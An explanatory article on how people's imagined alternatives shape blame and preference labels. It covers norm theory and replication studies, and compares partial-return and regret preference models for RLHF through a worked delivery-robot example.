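# How human counterfactual thinking shapes feedback and blame for AI agents

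## Background: imagined alternatives and training from feedback

When people judge what someone did, they often compare it with something that person could have done instead. A driver who turned left and hit a cyclist could have turned right, or waited. Psychologists call an imagined alternative to what happened a counterfactual, and since the early 1980s they have found that people form counterfactuals in fairly regular ways.

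People carry this habit over to AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions toward a goal, such as driving a car or playing a game. Developers train many of these agents on people's judgments of their behavior, so the alternatives those people had in mind affect the training. When an agent does harm, people decide whom to blame partly by imagining what would have happened if the agent, or the human alongside it, had acted differently.

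### Better and worse alternatives

*Counterfactual Thought* (Byrne, 2016), a review of the psychology, defines counterfactual thoughts as upward when the imagined alternative is better than what happened and downward when it is worse. A student with a middling grade can think "if only I had studied more" (upward) or "at least I studied a little, or I would have failed" (downward). *For Better and For Worse*, a study of frequent gamblers, summarizes several experiments in which upward thoughts were more common after failure and downward ones after success. There are exceptions, such as tourists who survived the 2004 tsunami in Southeast Asia, who thought far more about how it could have been worse than better and saw themselves as lucky.

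The direction of the comparison changes how people see the same result. Observers rated Olympic silver medalists as less happy than bronze medalists when they learned their places, and the usual explanation is that silver medalists imagine winning gold while bronze medalists imagine winning no medal. Upward thoughts make people feel worse, but they also help people improve. In experiments that Byrne reviews, people who thought about how they could have done better on a set of anagrams persisted longer on the next set than people who thought about how they could have done worse. Likewise, the same ten-minute delay by a delivery robot looks poor compared with a punctual delivery and quite good compared with a parcel left in a ditch.

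When people reflect on a past event without being prompted to imagine alternatives, they offer about twice as many plain causal explanations ("I met nobody new because I skipped the party") as counterfactual ones. Asking participants what could have gone differently may therefore produce some of the comparisons that an experiment measures.

### How preference labels train an agent

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on a numerical reward. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that reward down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, and proposed learning the reward from people's comparisons instead. The method is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In outline:

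1. The agent acts, and the software cuts short stretches out of the record. Each stretch is a segment: a sequence of situations and the actions the agent took in them.
2. A person, the labeler, looks at two segments and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label.
3. A learning algorithm adjusts a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, until it predicts the labelers' choices well.
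4. The agent practices on the learned reward and shifts toward behavior that earns more of it. Its new behavior supplies new segments, and the cycle repeats.

In the 2017 experiments, the segments were video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips. They could also rate the two clips as equally good or say that they could not compare them, and the researchers dropped the pairs that contractors could not compare. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

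The algorithm receives only the labeler's choice between clips. The labeler never states a reward or describes the alternative that made one clip look worse. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the algorithm's designer must therefore assume, explicitly or implicitly, how people get from what they want to what they choose. A preference model expresses this assumption as a formula for the probability that a labeler prefers one clip to another.

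Chatbots learn from the same kind of label. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe for language models: train the model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preferences, then optimize the language model against that reward model. The user's prompt takes the place of the situation, and the whole reply counts as one action. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred reply suggests an apology, an explanation and a new date, while the rejected one suggests saying "you were busy" and leaving the professor to deal with it.

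In this standard setup, the episode ends with the reply, which leaves little room for disagreement about what would have come next. The competing preference models therefore mostly make the same predictions about single chatbot replies, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note. The predictions differ when an agent makes many decisions in a row, which is why so much of the evidence comes from games and simulated vehicles.

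RLHF is also now only one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on text. Lambert places it alongside imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some newer methods skip the reward function and fit the agent's behavior to the labels directly. *SP3O* (2026), for example, uses people's preferences between segments to estimate how much more total reward one segment earned than the other, then updates the agent from those estimates. These methods still depend on the labeler's imagination, because the labels come from a person comparing two pieces of behavior.

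### Policy, reward, value and advantage

Lambert introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The situation, or *state*, is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 at each moment when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as turning the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F.

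The value of a situation is the total reward expected from then on if the agent follows a given policy. Suppose the room is at 66°F and an agent following the rule above would earn 50 points on average over the rest of the night. The value of that situation under that policy is 50, even though the current reward is 0.

Now suppose the heater stays off for one step, and the usual rule takes over again afterward. The room cools a little, takes longer to warm up, and the expected total falls to 47. The advantage of an action is the difference between these two totals:

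A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of situation s, and Q(s, a) is the total expected from taking action a there and following the policy from then on. Leaving the heater off has an advantage of 47 − 50 = −3, which means it is three points worse than following the policy.

An advantage is always relative to some policy. If the baseline is the best possible policy, no action can have an advantage above zero. Against a bad policy, such as one that leaves the heater off until the room drops to 60°F, turning the heater on at 66°F has a positive advantage. So the same action in the same situation can count as a mistake or an improvement, depending on the baseline. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses the best possible policy as its baseline. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar,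 Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) allows any policy, including one that the labeler only imagines.

### The logistic choice rule

People are not perfectly consistent, so preference models predict probabilities. Nearly all of them use the same formula. Give each segment a score, u₁ and u₂. Then

P(labeler prefers segment 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u₁ − u₂))

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal. A lead of 1 point raises it to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 4 to 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

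Zeng and colleagues explain the formula by assuming that the labeler perceives each option's score with some random error and picks whichever seems higher. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly. To fit the reward function, the algorithm computes a penalty for each label, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the person's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if that probability was 88% and about 2.13 if it was 12%. Adjusting the reward function to reduce the total penalty brings its predictions closer to the labels.

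Under the formula, the chance of an error is close to zero when one segment is far better than the other. But people sometimes press the wrong button even then, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random.

The formula does not specify what the score measures. Christiano and colleagues used the sum of rewards inside the segment, which later work calls the partial return. Other researchers keep the formula but use a different quantity as the score. The disagreement is largely about what labelers have in mind when they look at a clip.

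### Cause, responsibility and blame

A labeler can look at two segments, but someone judging an accident usually has only one course of events and must imagine the alternative. The person judging the accident may also be answering any of several different questions.

A causal judgment is a rating of how much someone or something brought about an outcome. It can apply to objects, since a fallen branch can cause a crash. Responsibility means having to answer for an outcome, and it need not involve wrongdoing. For example, a surgeon who rightly attempts a risky operation is responsible for that decision even if the patient dies. Blame adds the moral judgment that an agent did wrong. When a machine is involved, people may assign cause, responsibility and blame to different parties. A robot's jammed wheel may cause a collision, while the operating company is responsible and a technician who skipped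 an inspection is blamed.

Counterfactuals affect how people judge causes and assign blame. In one experiment that Byrne reviews, a runner took a painkiller, became tired as a side effect and lost her race. People rated the painkiller as more of a cause when another drug without side effects was available than when the other drug would have tired her too. In the case of blame, listeners blamed the victim of an attack more and the attacker less when a lawyer argued that the attack would not have happened if the victim had behaved differently.

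Yet people often wish away a different event from the one they call the cause. When a drunk driver swerves across the road and hits Mr. Jones, who is driving home by an unusual route, people name the drunk driver as the cause, but their "if only" thoughts are about Mr. Jones taking his usual road. Blame can also differ from "if only" thoughts. In another scenario, Joe fails to pick up his son from school, so a neighbor drives the boy home, and a drunk driver crashes into them and injures the boy. People imagine Joe acting differently, but still blame the drunk driver more. According to Byrne, people assign cause and blame to the strong cause, which goes along with crashes in general, but their imagined alternatives remove a condition that only made this crash possible. An experiment that records only participants' "if only" thoughts about an AI agent is therefore weak evidence of how much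 they blame it.

Blame also depends on whether people think the agent *could* have done something else and whether they think it *should* have. People blame a doctor whose patient dies of an allergic reaction if the doctor could have prescribed another drug and should have checked the patient's records for allergies. Duty also affects which alternatives people consider. When people hear about a man who got home too late to save his dying wife, partly because he had stopped to visit his elderly parents, they tend not to wish he had skipped the visit.

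### A delivery robot at a fork

We can compare the accounts with one example. A delivery robot comes to a fork and can take the street or a ridge track. The robot loses 1 point by taking the street, and from the far end it gains 5 more points on average, whatever policy is steering it. It loses 3 points by taking the ridge track. From the far end of the track, it gains 9 more points on average under a perfect policy and 5 under a policy that sometimes makes mistakes.

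| Route | Reward in the clip | Value afterward, perfect driver | Value afterward, driver that sometimes slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| Ridge track | −3 | 9 | 5 |

A labeler sees two clips that start at the fork, one for each route. Each clip stops at the end of the first stretch, before the robot delivers anything. The case resembles one from Dandekar and colleagues, in which a car can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road well away from it.

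The clips show the robot on the street and on the ridge, but the labeler has to imagine what would have come next and how well the robot would have driven. The accounts in the following sections disagree about what the judge compares the robot's action with. According to norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986, it is whatever alternative comes to mind most easily. Knox and colleagues say it is the best possible action, and they call the shortfall regret. In the belief-based preference model of Dandekar and colleagues, it is what the labeler believes this particular agent can do. Researchers who study counterfactual simulation, mostly in connection with blame, hold that people imagine the same event with the agent acting differently and compare the two outcomes.

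## Comparison with the alternative that comes most easily to mind

*Norm Theory* (Kahneman and Miller, 1986) tries to explain why some events seem normal and others surprising, and how strongly people react to them. It proposes that each event brings its own alternatives to mind after it happens. The more easily people can imagine a different course of events, the stranger the real one seems, and the more strongly they react if it ended badly.

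### The simulation heuristic

The theory builds on an earlier idea by Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky. In *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981), they suggested that people answer many questions about events by running a rough simulation in their heads. To predict how two friends will get along, people picture the friends meeting. To check whether a remark caused a quarrel, they imagine events without the remark and see whether the quarrel still happens. If the simulation reaches an outcome easily, people treat that outcome as likely, or as something that nearly happened.

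In one of Kahneman and Tversky's examples, Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees share a limousine to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after both of their flights were due to leave. Mr. Crane learns that his flight left on time, and Mr. Tees learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Of the students who read this, 96% said that Mr. Tees would be more upset. Both men had expected to miss their flights, so disappointed expectations can't explain the difference. Kahneman and Tversky argue that Mr. Tees can more easily imagine catching his flight, because he only has to imagine arriving five minutes earlier instead of 30.

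They then looked at what people change when they imagine an accident not happening. Two groups of about 60 students read about Mr. Jones, who brakes for an amber light that he could have driven through. When he sets off again, a boy on drugs drives a truck into his car at top speed and kills him. In the "route" version, Mr. Jones had left work at his regular time but taken the shore road for the view. In the "time" version, he had taken his regular road but left early to do some chores. The students wrote down how his family would finish the thought "If only...". The table shows how many students gave each answer first.

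| What the student changed | Route version | Time version |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Jones's route | 33 | 8 |
| The time he left work | 2 | 16 |
| His stop at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The boy being there | 13 | 18 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 |

Of the 59 answers that changed the route or the departure time, 49 had Mr. Jones do what he usually did. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to cross-country skiing, where going down from a peak is much easier than climbing back up. People mostly make "downhill" changes, which remove something surprising from the story, rather than "uphill" changes, which add something unlikely.

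Nobody wrote that Mr. Jones would have been safe if he had reached the intersection two or three seconds earlier, even though the least likely part of the story is that the two vehicles met at that exact moment. So people don't look for the most improbable condition and remove it, and they don't swap one arbitrary value for another, such as a slightly different arrival time.

Few students removed the boy either, although he was the obvious cause of the crash. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to focus. People change something about whoever they are thinking about, and the instructions had told the students to think as Mr. Jones's family. In a new version, the boy was named Tom and had grabbed the car keys during a quarrel with his father. When students answered as Tom's relatives, 68% removed Tom from the scene, mostly by keeping the keys from him. Only 28% mentioned Tom when they answered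 as Mr. Jones's relatives. If focus works the same way with machines, a survey question about what a robot could have done differently steers people toward imagining changes in the robot.

### Norms come after the event

Kahneman and Miller extended this from accidents to surprise in general. In their account, an event reminds people of similar past events, and people also construct alternatives they have never seen. The event seems normal if these alternatives mostly resemble it, and abnormal if a different course of events comes to mind easily.

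Kahneman and Miller argue that people can judge whether an event is surprising after it happens, by comparing it with what it brings to mind. They accept the more familiar point that people are surprised when an event breaks an expectation they already held, since that expectation will be among the things the event brings to mind. In their example, a restaurant guest tastes the soup and winces. If another guest then tastes soup from the same tureen and stifles a cry, an onlooker won't find it odd, even without having predicted it, because the cry brings the wince to mind and the two make sense together.

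They also give a way of measuring normality. Each possible value of some feature has an availability, which is how strongly the recalled and constructed examples bring it to mind. The normality of a value is its availability divided by the availability of the value that comes to mind most strongly:

normality(x) = availability(x) / highest availability

Suppose a delivery robot can take the street, which has an availability of 8, or the ridge track, which has an availability of 2. The street then has a normality of 1 and the ridge has 2/8, or 0.25. If an accident on the ridge reminds the robot's owner of earlier trips there, and the ridge's availability rises to 4, its normality rises to 0.5 while the street's stays at 1. Probabilities, by contrast, must add up to 1, so if the ridge became more probable, the street would have to become less probable.

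### One option alone or two side by side

Because each event brings up its own comparisons, people can rank two options differently depending on whether they see them together or separately. Kahneman and Miller describe an experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic in which two groups each rated a bet on a 20-point scale. One group gave a 7-in-36 chance of winning $9 an average rating of 9.4. The other group rated the same bet with an added 29-in-36 chance of losing five cents, and gave it an average of 14.4 even though the added loss makes it strictly worse.

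Kahneman and Miller's explanation is that people keep an option's most basic features fixed when they think of alternatives to it. They therefore compare a bet that risks five cents to win $9 with other bets that could lose money, and it looks excellent. When a bet has no possible loss, they compare it with other bets that can only win, and a modest chance of $9 looks mediocre.

People's choices between options can differ from their ratings of them. People chose a 31-in-36 chance of $3 about as often as a 7-in-36 chance of $13, but when they rated the bets for attractiveness, they gave the first 12.1 and the second 6.5.

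This may matter for how developers collect feedback. A labeler who compares two clips can judge each against the other, but one who scores a single clip at a time has to find a comparison elsewhere. If people judge clips the way they judge bets, a labeler's scores could disagree with the choices they would make between pairs.

### Which parts of an event people change

People find some parts of an event easier to imagine differently than others, a property known in the theory as mutability. The best-known pattern is the exceptionality effect. In one scenario, Mr. Adams has an accident on his regular route home, and Mr. White has a similar one on a route he takes only when he wants a change of scenery. Kahneman and Miller asked 92 people who would be more upset, and 82% chose Mr. White.

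Kahneman and Miller found the same pattern with a hitchhiker. Mr. Jones almost never picks up hitchhikers and Mr. Smith often does. Each gives a ride to a man who robs him. Of 138 people, 88% expected Mr. Jones, who had acted out of character, to feel more regret. But when asked whom others would criticize more, 77% said Mr. Smith, whose habit people considered unwise.

People also imagine undoing actions more readily than failures to act. In one scenario, Mr. Paul considers switching his shares from company A to company B but keeps them, while Mr. George switches from company B to company A. Each would have been $1,200 better off with company B, and 92% of 138 people said that Mr. George would feel more regret. According to Byrne, people thinking about Mr. George already have an alternative in mind because he used to own the better shares, whereas Mr. Paul's past looks the same as his present.

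The difference between actions and inactions depends on how far back people look. In research that Byrne reviews, people read about college choices that turned out badly and thought the person who had acted would feel worse in the short term, but the person who had done nothing would feel worse in the long term. People looking back over their own lives also tend to regret things they didn't do, such as getting more education.

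People also more readily imagine changing things that were under someone's control. In another version of the story about the man who gets home too late to save his dying wife, his delays include a traffic jam and a stop for a beer. Readers tend to wish he had skipped the beer rather than avoided the traffic. Similarly, people who lose a spouse or child in a car crash often dwell on something they did ("If only I had not let him go to the store that night"), even when another driver was at fault.

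But this preference for controllable events may depend on reading about them. In an experiment that Byrne describes, people chose between envelopes containing an easy or a difficult sum and then failed to solve the sum in time. People who only read about the task imagined choosing the other envelope, while those who had done it or watched it wished for more time or for pen and paper. Labelers who watch clips of a robot are closer to the watchers than to the readers, so they might wish for a better road, whereas someone reading an accident report would wish that the robot had chosen differently.

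Other things being equal, people also prefer to imagine improvements. In one scenario, Tom loses a tennis match when his opponent serves an ace, and Jim loses his on his own unforced error. Of 92 people, 85% thought that Jim would spend more time thinking about the match that night. Kahneman and Miller suggest that people find it easier to imagine the loser playing better than the winner playing worse. When several unrelated events lead to an outcome, people also tend to imagine the most recent one going differently.

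All of these patterns weaken or disappear when the story supplies a different alternative. For example, Byrne describes a gambler who usually makes medium-sized bets but makes a small one this time. When people learn that a large bet would have paid off, they wish he had bet large, even though that would also have been a departure from his routine. Byrne takes this as support for the idea that people change whatever already comes with an alternative. It also means that norm theory should matter less when someone has just seen the robot's other route than when they have to think of one.

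### Replicating the exceptionality effect

The original vignettes were short, and some of the samples were small. In *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, Kutscher and Feldman (2018) repeated three of the classic experiments with two samples of 342 Americans recruited online. They registered each experiment publicly before collecting data.

The first sample answered the hitchhiker and car accident questions, and the results were close to the originals. 92% expected more regret from the man who almost never picked up hitchhikers, compared with 88% in 1986. In the car accident, 81% chose the man on the unusual route, compared with 82% originally. People rated the two car accidents as about equally random, so they don't seem to have thought the unusual route made an accident more likely. People again expected regret and criticism to fall on different men, with 91% expecting others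 to criticize the man who often picked up hitchhikers.

The third experiment did not replicate on its original measure. In that story, a man walks in on a robbery at a store, is shot, and loses the use of his right arm. In Miller and Cathy McFarland's 1986 original, participants awarded him over $100,000 more if he was at a store he didn't usually visit. The effect size was d = 0.36, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between the two groups' average answers. Kutscher and Feldman got 0.09 in the first sample and 0.05 in the second, neither statistically significant. They did find an effect when they asked how much regret the man would feel, with d = 0.50 and 0.56.

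The replication may have failed for several reasons. The original paper didn't include the full story, so Kutscher and Feldman had to reconstruct it. Many answers in the first sample also clustered around the "typical award" of $500,000 mentioned in the question, although removing that figure for the second sample didn't help. People who set compensation may also try to reason like a judge and ignore the victim's routine. Or the original study may have overestimated the effect.

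Kutscher and Feldman also warn that the large effects come from questions that put two people side by side and ask which one feels worse, which makes the contrast hard to miss. In everyday life, people usually hear about one accident at a time, and studies that show each participant only one story have mostly found medium-sized effects. The effect of action and inaction may depend even more on this comparison. In a 1997 study by Ahogni N'gbala and Nyla Branscombe, it appeared when participants compared two people and was very weak when they read about only one.

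### What people undo and what they call the cause

Kahneman and Miller also claimed that people give more causal weight to the parts of an event that they can easily imagine differently. This has been the most disputed part of the theory. *Counterfactual Thinking and Ascriptions of Cause and Preventability* (Mandel and Lehman, 1996) reports three studies in which people read a scenario and answered questions about it. Participants' "if only" thoughts mostly matched their ideas about how someone could have prevented the outcome, and both focused on things that someone controlled. Their causal judgments instead focused on things that tend to be present when such outcomes happen and absent when they don't. In the third study, what people imagined differently was unrelated to what they called the cause.

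A later paper, *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments* (Mandel, 2003), tested whether imagining alternatives has any special effect on causal judgments. In one experiment, 192 students recalled a conflict with someone they knew. Some thought about how they or the other person could have made it turn out better, and others about what they or the other person had actually done that led to the result. All of them then rated how far the person they had thought about had caused the conflict, could have prevented it, was to blame and had control.

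Overall, students who imagined alternatives gave about the same ratings as students who thought about what had actually happened. For conflicts that had begun within the past month, students who thought about what had actually happened gave higher ratings. Two more experiments also found no reliable advantage for imagining alternatives. Mandel's explanation is that "If only I hadn't left work late, I would have avoided the accident" and "Given that I left work late, I was caught in the accident" mean roughly the same thing.

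This doesn't quite contradict the courtroom experiment in which a lawyer's argument about what the victim could have done shifted blame toward the victim. The lawyer gave listeners new information about whether different behavior would have changed the outcome, while Mandel's participants only reworded what they already knew.

Byrne replies that the mismatch is systematic, in that people blame the strong cause but wish away a condition that let it do harm. For example, they blame the drunk driver but wish the victim had taken the usual route. She also points to cases where people wish away the same thing they call the cause, such as the runner's painkiller.

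In *When Possibility Informs Reality*, Mandel and Spellman describe one way to connect counterfactual thinking with causal judgment. Imagining an alternative can change how probable people think it was, which can change whether the suspected cause seems to go along with the outcome. On this view, imagining alternatives affects causal judgments only indirectly, by changing people's beliefs about the facts.

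Some disagreements about causes may also come from people answering different questions. Kahneman and Miller borrow an example from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in which a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips because she is comparing today with days when he felt fine, and his doctor blames the ulcer because the doctor is comparing him with other patients. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sees a delivery robot every day might ask why it crashed today, while an engineer who runs the fleet might ask why this robot crashed and the others didn't.

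People may also imagine changing different things depending on whether they see the robot as a mechanism or as something that acts for reasons. In research that Byrne reviews, people changed the cause in a cause-and-effect story, but changed the action when someone had a reason for it. When they read that a staff shortage had closed a library early, they wished there had been no shortage. When they read that Paul had gone to a party to see old friends, they wished he hadn't gone. If this carries over to robots, someone who blames a crash on a sensor failure would wish for a better sensor, and someone who thinks the robot was trying to save time would wish it had taken the street.

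The objection is strong against the idea that people's "if only" thoughts reveal what they see as the cause, but much weaker against norm theory as an account of which alternatives people imagine and what they expect others to regret.

### A robot that leaves its usual route

Suppose one delivery robot usually takes the street but takes the ridge track once and knocks down a walker. Another robot takes the ridge track every day and has the same accident. Norm theory predicts that people will judge the first robot more harshly. Its usual route comes to mind at once, and imagining it on the street instead is a downhill change, from something unusual to something normal. To undo the second robot's accident by changing its route, people would have to imagine it breaking its routine.

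Both robots did the same thing at the same fork. A preference model that scores only the clip would give them the same score, because the clip doesn't show their earlier trips. If people judged the robots differently, the difference would therefore have to come from what they knew about each robot's past. That difference might still not be the exceptionality effect, because people could assume that the first robot was less practiced on the ridge. To rule this out, experimenters would have to tell participants that both robots drive equally well there.

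Research on how people judge other people gives the prediction some support. *A Tale of 2 Curries* reports two studies in which participants thought the people who caused an accident had been more negligent when exceptional circumstances came before it. Byrne also describes research in which people wanted a harsher punishment for a mugger when the victim had been walking home by an unusual route. But in that research the victim had broken a routine, whereas in the robot's case the robot that did the harm had broken it.

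In the psychology thesis *The Counterfactual Fallacy*, West names the mistake that could produce harsher judgments, which is to confuse the sense that something easily might not have happened with the sense that it ought not to have happened. If people make this mistake about robots, an accident they can easily imagine not happening would look more like wrongdoing.

However, the exceptionality effect replicates best when people predict someone's regret, and few people would ask how much regret a delivery robot feels. The relevant judgments for a robot are blame, negligence and compensation, and the evidence for the effect on those is mixed. The hitchhiker story suggests that the effect could reverse if people think the ridge track is reckless. They may then be harsher on the robot that takes it every day, just as they expected more criticism of the man who often picked up hitchhikers. The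 prediction is more plausible when both routes seem acceptable.

It is also unclear how often labelers would know an agent's routine. The clips in the early RLHF experiments were too short to show one. But Kahneman and Miller argue that people need very little evidence to form a norm. Someone who sees a single, unusually large insect of an unfamiliar species will expect the next one to be just as large. So a labeler who has watched a few clips of a robot on the street may already think of the street as its usual route, and could rate the first clip on the ridge lower for that reason.

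No published experiment seems to have tested this by varying whether an AI agent's harmful act was routine or exceptional for that agent. One of the closest is *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), in which 50 people judged a case where a human user and an AI system both contributed to a harmful outcome. They rated the AI as more of a cause than the user (80.4 on average, versus 42.2) and as more blameworthy (78.4 versus 45). Of their explanations, 18% mentioned a norm violation and 26% mentioned intent or foreseeability. But the norms were moral rules, and an act that breaks a moral rule can still be routine for an AI system. Every participant also judged the same kind of case, so the experiment can't show whether people would have blamed the AI less if it had always behaved that way.

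## Comparison with the best possible action

According to norm theory, people compare what a robot did with the alternatives that come easily to mind, which depend on memory and habit. The formulas that developers use to train agents have no term for memory or habit, and the oldest has no term for alternatives. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed a replacement that includes one alternative, the best action the agent could have taken at that moment.

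### Partial return

The older formula scores a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. For a segment with L steps,

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_L

The two partial returns then go into the logistic rule as the scores. This assumes that the labeler ignores what else the agent could have done and what is likely to happen after the clip. Knox and colleagues found this assumption in nearly all recent research on learning rewards from preferences, including OpenAI's work on ChatGPT.

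Partial return is popular partly because it is simple. The algorithm scores a clip by adding up the rewards that its current reward function assigns to the steps, without having to compute the best way to do the task.

Partial return, the sum of the rewards in a clip, gives strange results when the clip ends just before an important outcome. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash, so its partial return is 0. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash but scrapes the wall and loses points, so its partial return is lower than that of the car about to crash.

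Their other example is a task in which the agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. Two steps toward the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the formula predicts that labelers will be split evenly between them. The same thing happens in chess and soccer, where nearly all of the reward comes at the end.

### From partial return to regret

In the studies of norm theory, regret was a feeling that readers expected someone like Mr. Jones to have. In preference models, it is a number that measures how much expected reward the agent gave up by not acting in the best possible way.

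Start with a single step and no chance involved. Let V*(s) be the value of a situation under the best possible policy. Before the step, the agent could still expect V*(s). After it, the agent has collected a reward r and can expect V*(s′) from the new situation. So

regret of a step = V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)]

This is 0 if the action was the best one and positive otherwise.

For a longer segment, add up the regret of the steps. The value after each step is also the value before the next one, so everything in the middle cancels:

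regret of a segment = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

The formula still includes partial return, but it now also includes the values of the start and end points. In the task where each step subtracts 1 point, an agent that starts five steps from the goal has a V*(start) of −5. If it takes two steps toward the goal, it ends in a situation worth −3, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps away, it ends in a situation worth −7, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, which counts the two wasted steps and the two needed to get back.

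Chance complicates this, because a good decision can turn out badly. Suppose there is fog at the far end of the delivery robot's ridge track half the time. The far end is worth 7 points in fog and 11 in clear weather, which averages to the 9 points given earlier. Taking the track is worth −3 + 9 = 6 on average, and it is the best action. But on a foggy day, the formula above gives this action a regret of 6 − (−3 + 7) = 2.

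To fix this, Knox and colleagues add a term for luck, which is what the agent got minus what it could have expected from that action. On the foggy day, the term is 4 − 6 = −2, and the regret goes back to 0. (Without the term, the formula matches what later work calls the change-in-expected-return model.) The actual outcome then drops out, leaving

regret of a step = V*(s) − Q*(s, a) = −A*(s, a)

So regret is the advantage from the thermostat example with the sign reversed, measured against the best possible policy. The logistic rule works as before, except that the segment with *less* regret is now more likely to win:

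P(labeler prefers segment 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret₂ − regret₁))

### The robot at the fork

The delivery robot's best option from the fork is the ridge track, so the fork is worth 6 points. Here are both clips under both formulas.

| | Street | Ridge track |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −3 |
| Partial return plus value at the end | 4 | 6 |
| Regret | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Chance of being preferred, using partial return | 88% | 12% |
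| Chance of being preferred, using regret | 12% | 88% |

The predictions are exact opposites only because the clips stop early. If both clips ran until a perfect driver had delivered the parcel, and the rewards along the way equaled their averages, the partial returns would be 4 and 6, and partial return would also predict an 88% chance for the ridge track.

The two formulas always agree when both segments start in the same situation, finish the task and involve no chance, because the starting values cancel out and no reward is left to earn at the end. This matters for researchers who simulate labelers with a program. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites the 2022 results as a reason not to label short segments by their summed rewards, and applies the sum to whole runs instead.

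Norm theory predicts that a robot's routine affects how harshly people judge its accident on the ridge track, while the regret model predicts that the routine makes no difference. Taking the track has a regret of 0 if it was the best choice, whatever happened afterward. The regret model also compares only upward, because no action can be better than the best one, so it leaves out downward comparisons such as a labeler's thought that "at least it didn't end up in a ditch."

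### Would endless labels reveal the goal?

Which way of judging would be most useful for training is a separate question from how people actually judge. Suppose labelers followed a preference model exactly and repeatedly compared every possible pair of segments. Knox and colleagues call the model identifiable if any reward function that best fits those labels leads to the same best behavior as the true reward function. They prove that the regret model is identifiable and that the partial return model is not identifiable in several common situations.

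One of their proofs uses a gamble. An agent can play safe and get 0 points, or gamble, with a 50% chance of a win and a 50% chance of losing 10 points. If a win is worth 11 points, the gamble gains 0.5 points on average and the agent should take it. If a win is worth 9 points, the gamble loses 0.5 points on average and the agent should play safe. The table shows the labels from people who never make an error.

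| A win is worth | Best action | Ranking by partial return | Ranking by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Gamble | Win, then safe, then loss | Win and loss tied, then safe |
| 9 | Play safe | Win, then safe, then loss | Safe, then win and loss tied |

Labelers who use partial return give the same ranking in both cases, so no number of their labels can show whether the agent should gamble. Labelers who use regret judge the decision to gamble, so their rankings differ between the two cases. But they also have to call a win and a loss equally good, which many people would find hard.

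This proof depends on labelers being perfectly consistent. If they make errors at the rate given by the logistic rule, their errors give information about how much a win is worth. Labelers would pick the safe clip over the winning one about 17 times in a million if a win is worth 11, and about 123 times in a million if it is worth 9. With unlimited labels, an algorithm could tell the two values apart, though no real project will ever collect enough.

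A similar problem arises even when outcomes don't depend on chance. For example, an agent could finish a task in one step that loses 10 points, or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each of its steps loses 4 points (8 in total), but worse if each loses 6 (12 in total). When the clips are one step long, comparing their partial returns shows only that each detour step loses fewer points than the direct step, which is true in both cases.

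Making errors doesn't help with the last problem. If the reward function gives 2 extra points for every step, all segments of the same length gain the same amount, so the predicted labels stay the same, but the agent may behave very differently. In the task where every step costs 1 point until the agent reaches its goal, each step would now earn 1 point, and the agent would do best to stay away from the goal forever. Knox and colleagues had this problem in their experiments, and partial return did extremely badly until they found a workaround. They suspect it is one reason why researchers often make every run of a task the same length.

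They also used limited data to compare the models on 100 randomly generated delivery maps. Each model learned from labels it had produced itself. The regret model led to near-optimal behavior on more maps at every dataset size. Like the proofs, this experiment only shows what would happen if people judged by regret.

### What 1,812 human labels showed

Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. The van could also pick up coins worth $1 or hit roadblocks that cost $1. Reaching the destination earned $50 and running into a sheep cost $50, and either ended the trip.

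Participants learned these amounts and practiced driving the van before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The researchers first checked whether anything besides partial return affected people's choices. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's situation improved more from start to end. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 for the two values of that difference that had enough data to test.

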